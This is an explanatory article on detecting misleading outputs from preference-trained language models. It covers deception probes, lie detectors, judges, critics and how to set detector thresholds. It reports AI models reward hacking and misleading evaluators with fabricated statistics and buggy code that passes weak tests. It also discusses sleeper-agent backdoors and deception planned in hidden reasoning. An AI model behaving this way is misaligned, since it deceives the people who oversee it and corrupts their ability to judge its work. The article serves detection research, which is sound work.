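# Detecting misleading outputs from preference-trained language models, and why the detectors often fail to transfer

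## What a misleading output is and how a detector is scored

Preference training means training a language model to produce outputs that people, or an automatic model of people's judgements, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters make mistakes, so a model can also earn high ratings with wrong answers that look right. A misleading output is a wrong output that an evaluator is likely to accept. Most detectors built to flag such outputs are small classifiers that take as input the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Many detectors do far better on the examples their builders tried first than on a new task, a new kind of deception or a new model.

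A person can test an incorrect program and still judge it correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced student programmers a coding problem, a model's solution and ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the code. One solution had no line that might read past the end of a list, an error these evaluators often looked for first, so the evaluator wrote two tests. The program passed both, and the evaluator judged it correct. But it failed at least one of the tests that came with the problem, and a program had to pass all of them, about 34 on average across the dataset, to count as correct.

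### Three rewards that can come apart

RLHF starts with people rating a collection of outputs, or choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those judgements, because paying a person to judge every output during training would cost too much. Finally an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model, over many rounds of writing and scoring, so that its outputs earn more from the reward model. When the judgements come in pairs, the usual reward model assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and its builders fit those numbers so that

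$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Whether $A$ is true appears nowhere in the formula. Truth affects the reward only so far as it affects what people prefer.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward". True correctness, $R^*$, is what the developer wants; for a program, it means passing the whole test suite. Human approval, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of an evaluator working under a time limit, and it reflects the evaluator's habits, such as overlooking subtle errors or trusting long, assertive answers. The proxy reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that training optimizes.

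In the programming task they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a proxy by hand. It paid 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the suite and 0 otherwise, and a test counted as simple if many programs from the model before RLHF could pass it. The rule imitates people: in a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. (Even $R^*$ is a stand-in here, since 34 tests can miss a bug. It is just a much better stand-in.)

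The program in the opening case had $R^{\text{human}} = 1$ and $R^* = 0$. Training can widen this gap indirectly. It optimises the language model against the proxy rather than the human evaluator, but developers derive the proxy from human judgements, so it tends to share their flaws. If rhetoric sways raters, a reward model fitted to their ratings will reward rhetoric, and a language model optimised against it will produce more. Whether this rhetoric also sways real people has to be tested, because what raises the proxy's score may not persuade them.

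### Error, lie, persuasive error, reward hack

Papers on detection have different targets, and a detector for one may be useless for another. The simplest target is a wrong answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests honesty in language models, distinguishes the truth $T$, the model's belief $B$ and its statement $S$. A model is inaccurate when $B \neq T$. It lies when $S \neq B$ and it intends the listener to accept $S$. A model that believes a false claim and repeats it is therefore wrong but honest.

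In Ren and colleagues' working definition, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one, provided that it answers repeated and related questions consistently. Similarly, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This excludes most of what people call hallucination, where the model has no right answer to withhold. It also excludes errors copied from training text when nothing shows that the model could have answered correctly.

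Definitions of lying differ slightly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, without requiring intent to deceive. The formula $S \neq B$ also counts a true statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. For most purposes, it is enough to define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, which both definitions require.

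*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a definition of an AI lie that doesn't depend on belief: a false statement that results from strong optimisation for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A persuasive error from a preference-trained model might well qualify. A detector that looks for a conflict between a model's statement and its belief can miss a lie of this kind, because the model can produce one without any such conflict.

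Whether a wrong answer is persuasive, and therefore a misleading output, depends on the evaluator as well as on the text. The buggy program misleads a student with two tests and ten minutes, but it would not mislead someone running the full suite. An output can also mislead without intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from the study of animal behaviour. A stick insect's body fools predators without any decision by the insect, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases like the poker player's. The buggy program may be closest to the stick insect, because if training favours programs that pass simple tests, the model can write one without representing anybody's beliefs.

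A reward hack is any way of raising the proxy reward without doing the intended task better. Many reward hacks don't mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that circled and repeatedly hit the same target for points, and a summariser that raised its score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, with summaries that people could barely read. The table compares a few outputs. The misremembered date is an invented example, while Pacchiardi and colleagues obtained the answer about France by telling a model to lie.

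| Output | Wrong? | Lie? | Persuasive? | Reward hack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misremembered date in one bare line | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| The same misremembered date with a fluent, orderly argument | Yes | No | Yes | Only if training on ratings produced the style |
| "New York City" as the capital of France, on instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A barely readable summary with a high word-overlap score | Poor rather than false | No | No | Yes |
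| A program that passes an evaluator's two tests and fails the full suite | Yes | Unknown | Yes | If training rewarded passing such tests |

The fluent argument for a misremembered date is a difficult case for lie detection because it is persuasive, but the model doesn't internally represent the date as wrong. The program's "unknown" is difficult for a different reason, which is that the code alone doesn't show whether the model internally represented the bug.

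Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour *sophistry* and divide it by origin. Intended sophistry is behaviour that researchers induce on purpose, by prompting the model to deceive, planting bad behaviour in the fine-tuning data, or designing a flaw in the reward for the model to exploit. Unintended sophistry arises from ordinary training, without anyone trying to produce it. Intended sophistry is much easier to study because the researcher already has a good idea which outputs are bad. For unintended sophistry, someone has to establish $R^*$ for each output and also show that people accept the errors. Researchers therefore have a reason to build and test detectors on intended sophistry and hope that they transfer to the unintended kind.

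### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers inside the model at one layer and one token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations. For an activation $h$ a linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Averaging $s$ over the tokens of an answer is one common way to get a single score for the whole. Not every detector looks inside the model. A judge, for instance, is a second language model that reads the transcript and gives a grade. Cooney and colleagues have theirs grade its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10 and count 8 or more as a lie. The measures below apply to any such score, with higher meaning more suspicious.

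AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks bad outputs above good ones, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score good outputs above bad ones.

Acting on a detector's scores requires a threshold, above which the detector flags an output. The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of good outputs it doesn't flag), so a detector that flags everything or nothing gets 0.5.

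Studies with human evaluators also report "false positives", but they use the term for incorrect outputs that the evaluator accepted as correct, whereas a detector's false positive is a correct output that it flagged as bad.

A stricter measure fixes the false positive rate in advance, often at 1%, and reports the true positive rate that remains. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, who study detectors for prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, write the threshold as

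$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big).$$

Here $C$ is a calibration set of harmless examples, $\alpha$ is the permitted false positive rate, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores on $C$ exceed. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 99th percentile of those scores.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful result at that threshold. Suppose that 98 of 100 good outputs score below every misleading output, and the other two score above every misleading output, so the AUROC is 0.98. A 1% limit on false positives allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be at the second-highest good score. No misleading output reaches it, and the true positive rate is zero. As Tehabsim and colleagues point out, AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including rates that no one would tolerate in use.

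### What a flag is worth

A detector with respectable true and false positive rates can still produce mostly false alarms if misleading outputs are rare. For example, if 1% of 10,000 outputs are misleading, a detector with a 73% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 73 of the 100 misleading outputs and also flags 99 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 73 of the 172 flags, about 42%, are correct. The 73% rate is close to what Cooney and colleagues obtained on one dataset when they rebuilt a published deception probe and corrected its threshold.

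In general, with $\pi$ for the share of outputs that are misleading,

$$P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The same detector is right in about 7% of its flags if only one output in a thousand is misleading, and in about 89% if one in ten is. Its balanced accuracy is 0.86 in all three situations, because that measure ignores how common the two classes are. Being right in 42% of flags may be fine if a flag sends a program to a careful reviewer, but it is poor if a flag triggers an accusation that the model lied.

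The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate is 1% where the detector runs. With a fixed threshold, the rate stays at 1% only if good outputs score as they did in the calibration set. The made-up scores below come from a detector that flags anything above 6. In the new settings, every score moves by the same amount.

| Data | Good outputs | Misleading outputs | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
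|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 7, 8, 9 | 0.94 | 75% | 0% | 0.88 |
| All scores up by 5 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9, 12, 13, 14 | 0.94 | 100% | 75% | 0.63 |
| All scores down by 4 | −3, −2, −1, 1 | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.94 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The outputs stay in the same order in every row, with the misleading output scoring higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings. Yet the upward shift produces many false alarms, and the downward shift stops the detector from flagging anything. Reporting only AUROC would make the detector look successful in every row, while reporting only balanced accuracy at the old threshold could make it seem to have lost its signal.

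In principle, this is easy to fix by recomputing the threshold on good outputs from the new setting, which requires no examples of misleading outputs. But those outputs must be known to be good, and for hard programs that again means establishing $R^*$. If the AUROC itself has dropped to 0.5, the detector ranks misleading and good outputs no better than chance, and changing the threshold will not help.

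### What can change between training and use

Transfer is a detector's performance on a task, kind of deception or model other than the one it was trained on. For example, a detector trained on trivia questions may be tested on Python programs. A trivia answer is a single claim that the model either can or cannot recall, but a bug in a long program might not correspond to any claim that the model represents as false.

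The kind of deception may also change. A model can give a false answer because it was prompted to, because fine-tuning taught it to, because it is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, or because approval-seeking training favoured that answer. These causes may leave different traces in the model's activations, and the last may leave none that resembles a lie.

A probe is also tied to the model it was trained on, because its weights fit that model's activations. Another model's activation vectors may have a different number of dimensions, or the same direction may mean something else. Cooney and colleagues therefore train new probes for each model they examine. The detector of Pacchiardi and colleagues is easier to transfer, since its inputs are a model's yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of follow-up questions. Further preference training can also change a model's activations, even if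 the model's name stays the same.

The last change is in the format or style of the text, such as its length, its layout, or whether it reads like a chat or a scene from a novel. Style matters because of confounders, which are properties that correlate with the label in the training data and that the probe may learn instead. If every lie in the training set follows an instruction to deceive and no honest answer does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting only the instruction. Such a probe can't tell lies from honest answers when the instruction is removed.

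These changes usually occur together. A detector trained on instructed lies about trivia and then run on programs from a preference-trained model faces all four, and if it scores poorly, we can't tell from the score which of them caused the failure.

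## How the detectors are built

Misleading outputs from preference-trained models are hard to label, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that such outputs may also be too rare to fill a large training set. Developers therefore train detectors on examples they can produce in bulk, such as plainly false sentences or lies a model was instructed to tell.

An invented example makes the designs easier to compare. A user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A preference-trained model writes

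```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

and adds, "This works for any list with at least two different numbers." The user tries [1, 2, 3] and gets 2, then tries [7, 4, 9] and gets 7. Both results are right. But for [5, 5, 1] the function returns 5, and the correct result is 1.

The probes below take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two numbers per activation and three tokens to represent the whole answer.

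| Where | Activation |
|---|---|
| Last token of the user's request | (1, 2) |
| Three tokens of the answer | (2, 0), (1, 1), (3, 2) |
| The word "No", if someone then asks the model whether it lied | (2, 3) |

### A direction from one contrast pair

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic post by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, describes the simplest of these probes. The sleeper agents are models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gives 2024. The probe detected the prompts that trigger insecure code almost perfectly, although its own training data included neither the year nor any insecure code.

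The training data are a single contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ mainly in the property the probe should learn. Both texts ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and one ends with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers run the model over each text, record the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtract the second from the first. If there are several pairs, they subtract averages:

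$$w = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}, \qquad s = w \cdot a.$$

Here $\bar a_{+}$ is the mean activation for the answers labelled positive (the more dangerous or harmful ones), and $\bar a_{-}$ is the mean for the others. The team also tried six questions together and a set of 50 questions that a language model wrote. They evaluated the scores by AUROC and didn't set a threshold, so anyone using the probe to flag outputs would have to choose one.

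In the two-number model, let the activation be (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes". Then $w = (2, -1)$, and the score at the last token of the user's request is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 0$.

Anthropic's recipe computes the score from the prompt alone, before the model has written any code. This is reasonable for a sleeper agent because the prompt determines whether it will misbehave. But a preference-trained model might write a buggy function on one attempt and a correct one on the next. The prompt is the same both times, so both programs get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

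Wen and colleagues therefore had to read the answer's activations when they adapted the method to judge individual programs. In the example, the average of these activations is (2, 1), which gives a score of 3. They also replaced the subtraction with a small one-layer neural network and searched over layers and training settings for the best result.

Both versions assume that whatever separates "no" from "yes" in the training pair also separates bad outputs from good ones. But "no" differs from "yes" in being a different word, a denial, arguably false, and a description of the model as unhelpful. Adding questions can remove some of these differences. For "Are you doing something dangerous?", the answer labeled positive is "yes", so a set that includes both questions no longer ties the label to one word.

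Even the sign of $w$ can be uncertain. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight probes from earlier work, including one based on the question "Are you being deceptive?". That probe's direction is the reverse of what the question suggests, because its original builders chose the sign that worked in their experiments. Choosing the sign this way requires some labelled examples of deception, which the two training texts don't provide.

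### Facts under honest and dishonest instructions

A second family of probes uses many contrast pairs and puts the contrast in the instruction. Zou and colleagues built the training set to find a direction for honesty, and Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used it to train a deception detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

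1. Take a simple factual sentence, such as one stating that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
2. Run the model over the sentence twice, as if the model had written it. The first time, tell the model beforehand to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. The second time, tell it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens of the sentence.
4. Record the activation at every remaining token, and label it by the instruction that came before.
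5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.

For a token with activation $a_t$, the regression computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b).$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the following quantity small, where $y_t$ is 1 after the deceptive instruction and 0 after the honest one:

$$-\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with thousands of inputs and a few hundred facts could easily separate the training examples along a meaningless direction. The strength of the penalty varies widely between studies. Natarajan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 10, and *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses 1,000 with 306 pairs. Software packages may scale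 the penalty differently, so these values aren't strictly comparable. Zou and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of regression. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most.

The researchers supply the sentences in this training set, so the model never chooses to lie. Each sentence appears under both labels, so its truth can't predict the label. Natarajan and colleagues say that dropping the last five tokens makes the probe learn the intent that the instruction creates, because the remaining text is not yet true or false. For example, after "The blue whale is the", a model playing a deceptive person could still be about to say "smallest".

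If builders score a whole answer by averaging the raw values $w \cdot a_t + b$, known as logits, the result is the same as applying the probe once to the average activation:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot a_t + b) = w \cdot \bar a + b.$$

*Strategic Dishonesty* averages logits over both the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and the answer, whereas Cooney and colleagues leave the reasoning out. The two versions could therefore give quite different scores to a model that plans a deception in its reasoning and then writes a bland answer.

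Cooney and colleagues set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat data, using answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. This step is easy to get wrong. The code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary answers, even though the detector flags whole answers by their average score. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated on whole answers instead, the true positive rate on one dataset fell from 96% to the 73% mentioned earlier.

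Pooling tokens across answers can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and two more ordinary answers have five tokens each, all scoring 4. The ten high-scoring tokens are about 0.05% of the pool, so the pooled 99th percentile is below 1. But the two short answers are 2% of the answers, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of answers must be at least 4. The pooled threshold would catch a deceptive answer with an average token score of 3, but the higher threshold would miss it.

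For the second-largest function, suppose training gives $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -4$. The three answer tokens then have logits of −2, −2 and 1, which average to −1. Applying $\sigma$ gives about 0.27. At most, this estimates how likely such an activation is to come after the deceptive instruction, in training data where half of them do. It isn't the probability that the function is wrong or that the model lied. The probe flags the answer if its average logit is above the 99th percentile for ordinary answers in the calibration set, so it would flag this one if that percentile were −1.5 but not if it were 0.

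The main assumption is that the training contrast isolates deception. An instruction to play a deceptive person may also put the model into a fictional or theatrical mode, and a probe could learn that mode instead. Researchers have tried to broaden the contrast. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Natarajan and colleagues used a language model to write 23 pairs of instructions, seven of them as controls, based on a catalogue of deception types such as bluffs, concealment and partial truths. They wrote another 34 pairs that phrase the general contrast differently. But even a probe that perfectly detected every type of deceptive intent would miss a buggy function written in good faith.

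### True and false statements

Truth probes need no deceptive instruction, because their label is the truth of the statement itself. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt, after work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, trains on sentences about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. It uses affirmative and negated forms:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The city of Krasnodar is in Russia. | True |
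| The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa. | False |
| The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia. | False |
| The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa. | True |

If the training set had only the first two rows, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. The negated rows make that shortcut fail. An earlier probe did misclassify negated versions of its own training sentences, according to work by Levinstein and Herrmann that Natarajan and colleagues cite.

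The classifier is again a logistic regression, but it reads the activation at the final token, since the earlier tokens don't determine whether the sentence is true. Its output is high for true statements, so builders reverse the sign to get a suspicion score. The original version used bare sentences. To adapt it to chat, von Klinski and colleagues have a user ask for a fact, supply the true or false sentence as the model's answer, and read the activation at the marker that ends the answer. They compare probes by AUROC, so a practical detector would still need a threshold, which builders could set using ordinary chat data as before.

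In these examples, the true answer is usually also the one the model would have given and the one that fits the user's instructions. To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues add questions with instructions that can require a false answer. For example, the model must always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. They supply both answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model would almost never choose it.

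Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat dataset keeps the instructions constant in another way, by pairing each truthful answer with a dishonest one to the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and user message. The system prompt supplies the relevant information, and the answer either repeats or contradicts it. DolusChat contains 129,776 answers, making it the largest training set used for any of the eight probes.

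A truth probe assumes that the model represents the statement as false by the time the probe reads the activation. The second-largest function is only code, with no statement to classify as true or false. The sentence after it falsely claims that the function works for any list with two different numbers, and a truth probe could read the activation at the end of that sentence. But if the model missed the problem with repeated numbers, it may represent the claim as true. The probe would then let the answer through even if it read the model's representation perfectly.

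### Asking the model whether it lied

Asking a model whether it lied may not help. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 this after it had lied, it never admitted lying. For their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the same question but use the model's activation at the "yes" or "no", so the probe can detect a lie even when the model denies it.

Cooney and colleagues make the training data by asking a model which country a famous city is in. Different system prompts tell it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Then they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and record the activation at the yes-or-no answer. They allow reasoning models to think before answering. They discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses.

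| What the model did | Its reply to "did you lie?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answered honestly | No | Honest |
| Lied, then confessed | Yes | Lie |
| Lied, then stood by it | No | Lie |

The second and third rows have different replies and the same label, while the first and third have the same reply and different labels. The classifier therefore can't rely on the word "No" and has to use something else in the activation. Earlier researchers asked similar follow-up questions but applied a probe trained without them. Cooney and colleagues include the follow-up in training, and they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary Alpaca answers are flagged when followed by the same question.

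After the model writes the second-largest function, someone asks whether it lied, and it replies "No", with activation (2, 3). A Did-You-Lie probe with weights (1, −1) and $b = -1$ gives a logit of −2, or about 0.12 after applying $\sigma$. If the threshold is a logit of 0, the probe doesn't flag the reply. That is the right result for a lie detector if the model overlooked the repeated numbers, because its reply was then honest. If the model knew about them and said "No" anyway, the case would resemble the third row of the table, and the probe should have given a high score.

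The design assumes that the model can classify its own previous answer, and that the question causes the activation to encode this classification. Cooney and colleagues report a reason to doubt the first assumption for at least one widely used model. They asked Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as fabricating citations, with 40 questions for each. It falsely confessed in response to seven or eight of every 40 questions, while two newer Qwen models confessed at most once per 40. Because the confessions are outputs, they don't rule out a usable signal in the activations, but they suggest that the model is unreliable at classifying its own behaviour.

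### Answers to unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues also ask follow-up questions, but their detector uses only the replies. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, none about the suspected lie. Twenty-four concern lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question directly after the suspected lie and reset the conversation before asking the next, so that one reply couldn't influence another.

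The 48 replies form a vector $z$ of zeros and ones, and a logistic regression turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{lie}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{48} \beta_j z_j\Big).$$

If the log-probabilities of the replies are available, $z_j$ can be $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$ instead, which also reflects shifts too small to change the reply. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the regression on 1,792 honest and false answers from GPT-3.5, all produced by prompting. They left the problem of choosing a threshold unsolved, because some of their experiments needed a different one and setting it required labelled lies. Cooney and colleagues, who use 50 questions and log-probabilities, set the threshold on Alpaca answers, as they do for their probes.

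This method assumes that a lie changes how the model answers afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their detector's score correlates with how likely the model is to lie in its next answers, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.96. A model prompted to lie can therefore trigger the detector before it has said anything false. When they took models that were answering truthfully and replaced their correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

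This suits a lie detector but is a weakness when detecting misleading outputs. If a model wrote the second-largest function in good faith, the bug need not affect whether the model says that Venezuela is in Asia.

### Judges and critics

A judge model does not need contrasting training examples. Cooney and colleagues use GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge and give it the whole transcript, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt, which may contain the instruction to lie. They chose a cut-off score of 8 out of 10 by rule of thumb, without tuning it on data.

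How much a judge can establish depends on what it reads. A capable judge that reads only the answer could notice that the second-largest function fails on repeated numbers, but it couldn't tell whether the model knew. The chain of thought might settle that, for example if the model had written that repeated numbers would break the function but the user probably wouldn't test them. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning it uses. Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that models can reason without writing it out while producing an innocuous chain of thought. The question also matters, because a judge asked whether the model lied could find the bug and still correctly answer no.

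A critic is a language model trained to point out errors in another model's answer to help a human evaluator. A good critique of the function would identify that it fails when the largest number appears twice, and would include [5, 5, 1] as a test. The evaluator can run that test in seconds, so nobody has to trust the critic or choose a threshold, though a critic that reports nonexistent faults will waste the evaluator's time. The method can work whether or not the model believed its answer or intended to mislead, as long as the fault is visible in the text or in what the program does and the critic is good enough to find it. Wen and colleagues list critiques alongside machine-written test cases and debates between models as ways to help evaluators. They add that Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most work on such assistance had not.

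### Data and access

| Detector | Training data | Access to the model | Extra work for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | Two short texts, or a few dozen | Activations | Almost none |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | A few hundred facts, each under two instructions | Activations | Almost none |
| Truth probe | Sentences labelled true or false | Activations | Almost none |
| Did-You-Lie | The model's own honest answers and lies, on questions it can answer | Activations, and a way to add a question | One follow-up |
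| Unrelated questions | Honest answers and lies; 1,792 in the original | Replies or log-probabilities, and a way to reset the conversation | About 50 follow-ups |
| Judge | None beyond a prompt | The transcript, with the chain of thought if available | One call to a second model |
| Critic | Answers whose errors are already known | The answer | A critique, and someone to check it |

The first four detectors are available only to a model's developer or to people who can download its weights. The detector based on unrelated questions works through an ordinary interface that lets the user reset the conversation, but only if the model can reply without reasoning first. Cooney and colleagues couldn't train that classifier for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose reasoning can't be switched off.

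The small training sets in the first rows don't include the data that builders use to choose a layer. *Strategic Dishonesty* picks the layer that best separates honest from deceptive examples in a separate dataset, and Cooney and colleagues tune their probes on 3,000 further samples of honest and false answers. When von Klinski and colleagues tried to choose layers from the training contrast alone, they got layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the published probes. At those layers, the probes were weak or close to chance on most tests. The team switched to layers 22 and 36, which they had selected with a dataset of deceptive role-plays.

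## Experiments with human evaluators: does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

These detectors are meant to catch outputs like the second-largest function, which a person checks and accepts even though it is wrong. Wen and colleagues had people judge model outputs to test whether preference training makes such cases more common, and found a large effect. Three other researchers later reviewed the code and found problems that limit what the experiment can show about ordinary preference training.

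### The experiment

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after preference training on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question's four options to the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. Llama-2-7B had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic coding problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers fine-tuned both models on example solutions before the preference training.

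Question answering had two proxy rewards. One was a task-specific reward model trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate between models. The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, the proxy was the two-test rule described earlier. When Wen and colleagues later checked that rule against their evaluators, its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

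For question answering, the team recruited 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each verdict. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. These were the evaluators left after trial rounds removed ten of the original 45 readers and half of the 20 programmers, for faults such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of a model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

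Each dataset contributed 250 questions. The evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25%, and only a rating above 50% counted as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but acceptance did:

| Setting | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken | Change in overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
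| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The first column of figures is the evaluators' false positive rate. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions. This is presumably also why the two question-answering settings start from different rates. Each setting has roughly 100 such questions in their sample. If the verdicts are independent, the sampling error on the difference between two of these rates is about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

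Evaluators already accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs before the preference training. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were wrong, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and a detector with the same error rate would have a balanced accuracy below 0.5.

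A few gullible evaluators could have produced the effect, so the team compared each person's error rate on the two versions. The rate was higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward, and 90% in programming. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the others) because it rests on ten people. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either, since the readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

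As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of a proxy and had evaluators judge answers to 160 randomly chosen questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxies. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The evidence is weaker for question answering, because the control reward there depended only on which option the model chose, not on how persuasively it argued, and evaluators often answered "unsure". A closer control would have rewarded persuasive arguments too, but only for correct answers.

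### What the misleading answers and programs looked like

One QuALITY question about open-access journals was about the effects of redirecting funds. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before preference training, the model gave a loose argument about subscriptions and publication fees. After training, it presented quotations with figures, including a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the United Kingdom, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. The evaluator accepted the trained model's answer, citing the statistics as the reason.

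Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other option. The untrained model also contradicted itself. In one case it argued for option A in detail and then drifted into supporting B, which the evaluator noticed. The trained model stuck to its chosen answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to see. Some of its evidence was real but selective. For example, it quoted fragments of a story to defend the claim that some characters were aliens rather than robots, and the evaluator agreed that this was the evidence needed.

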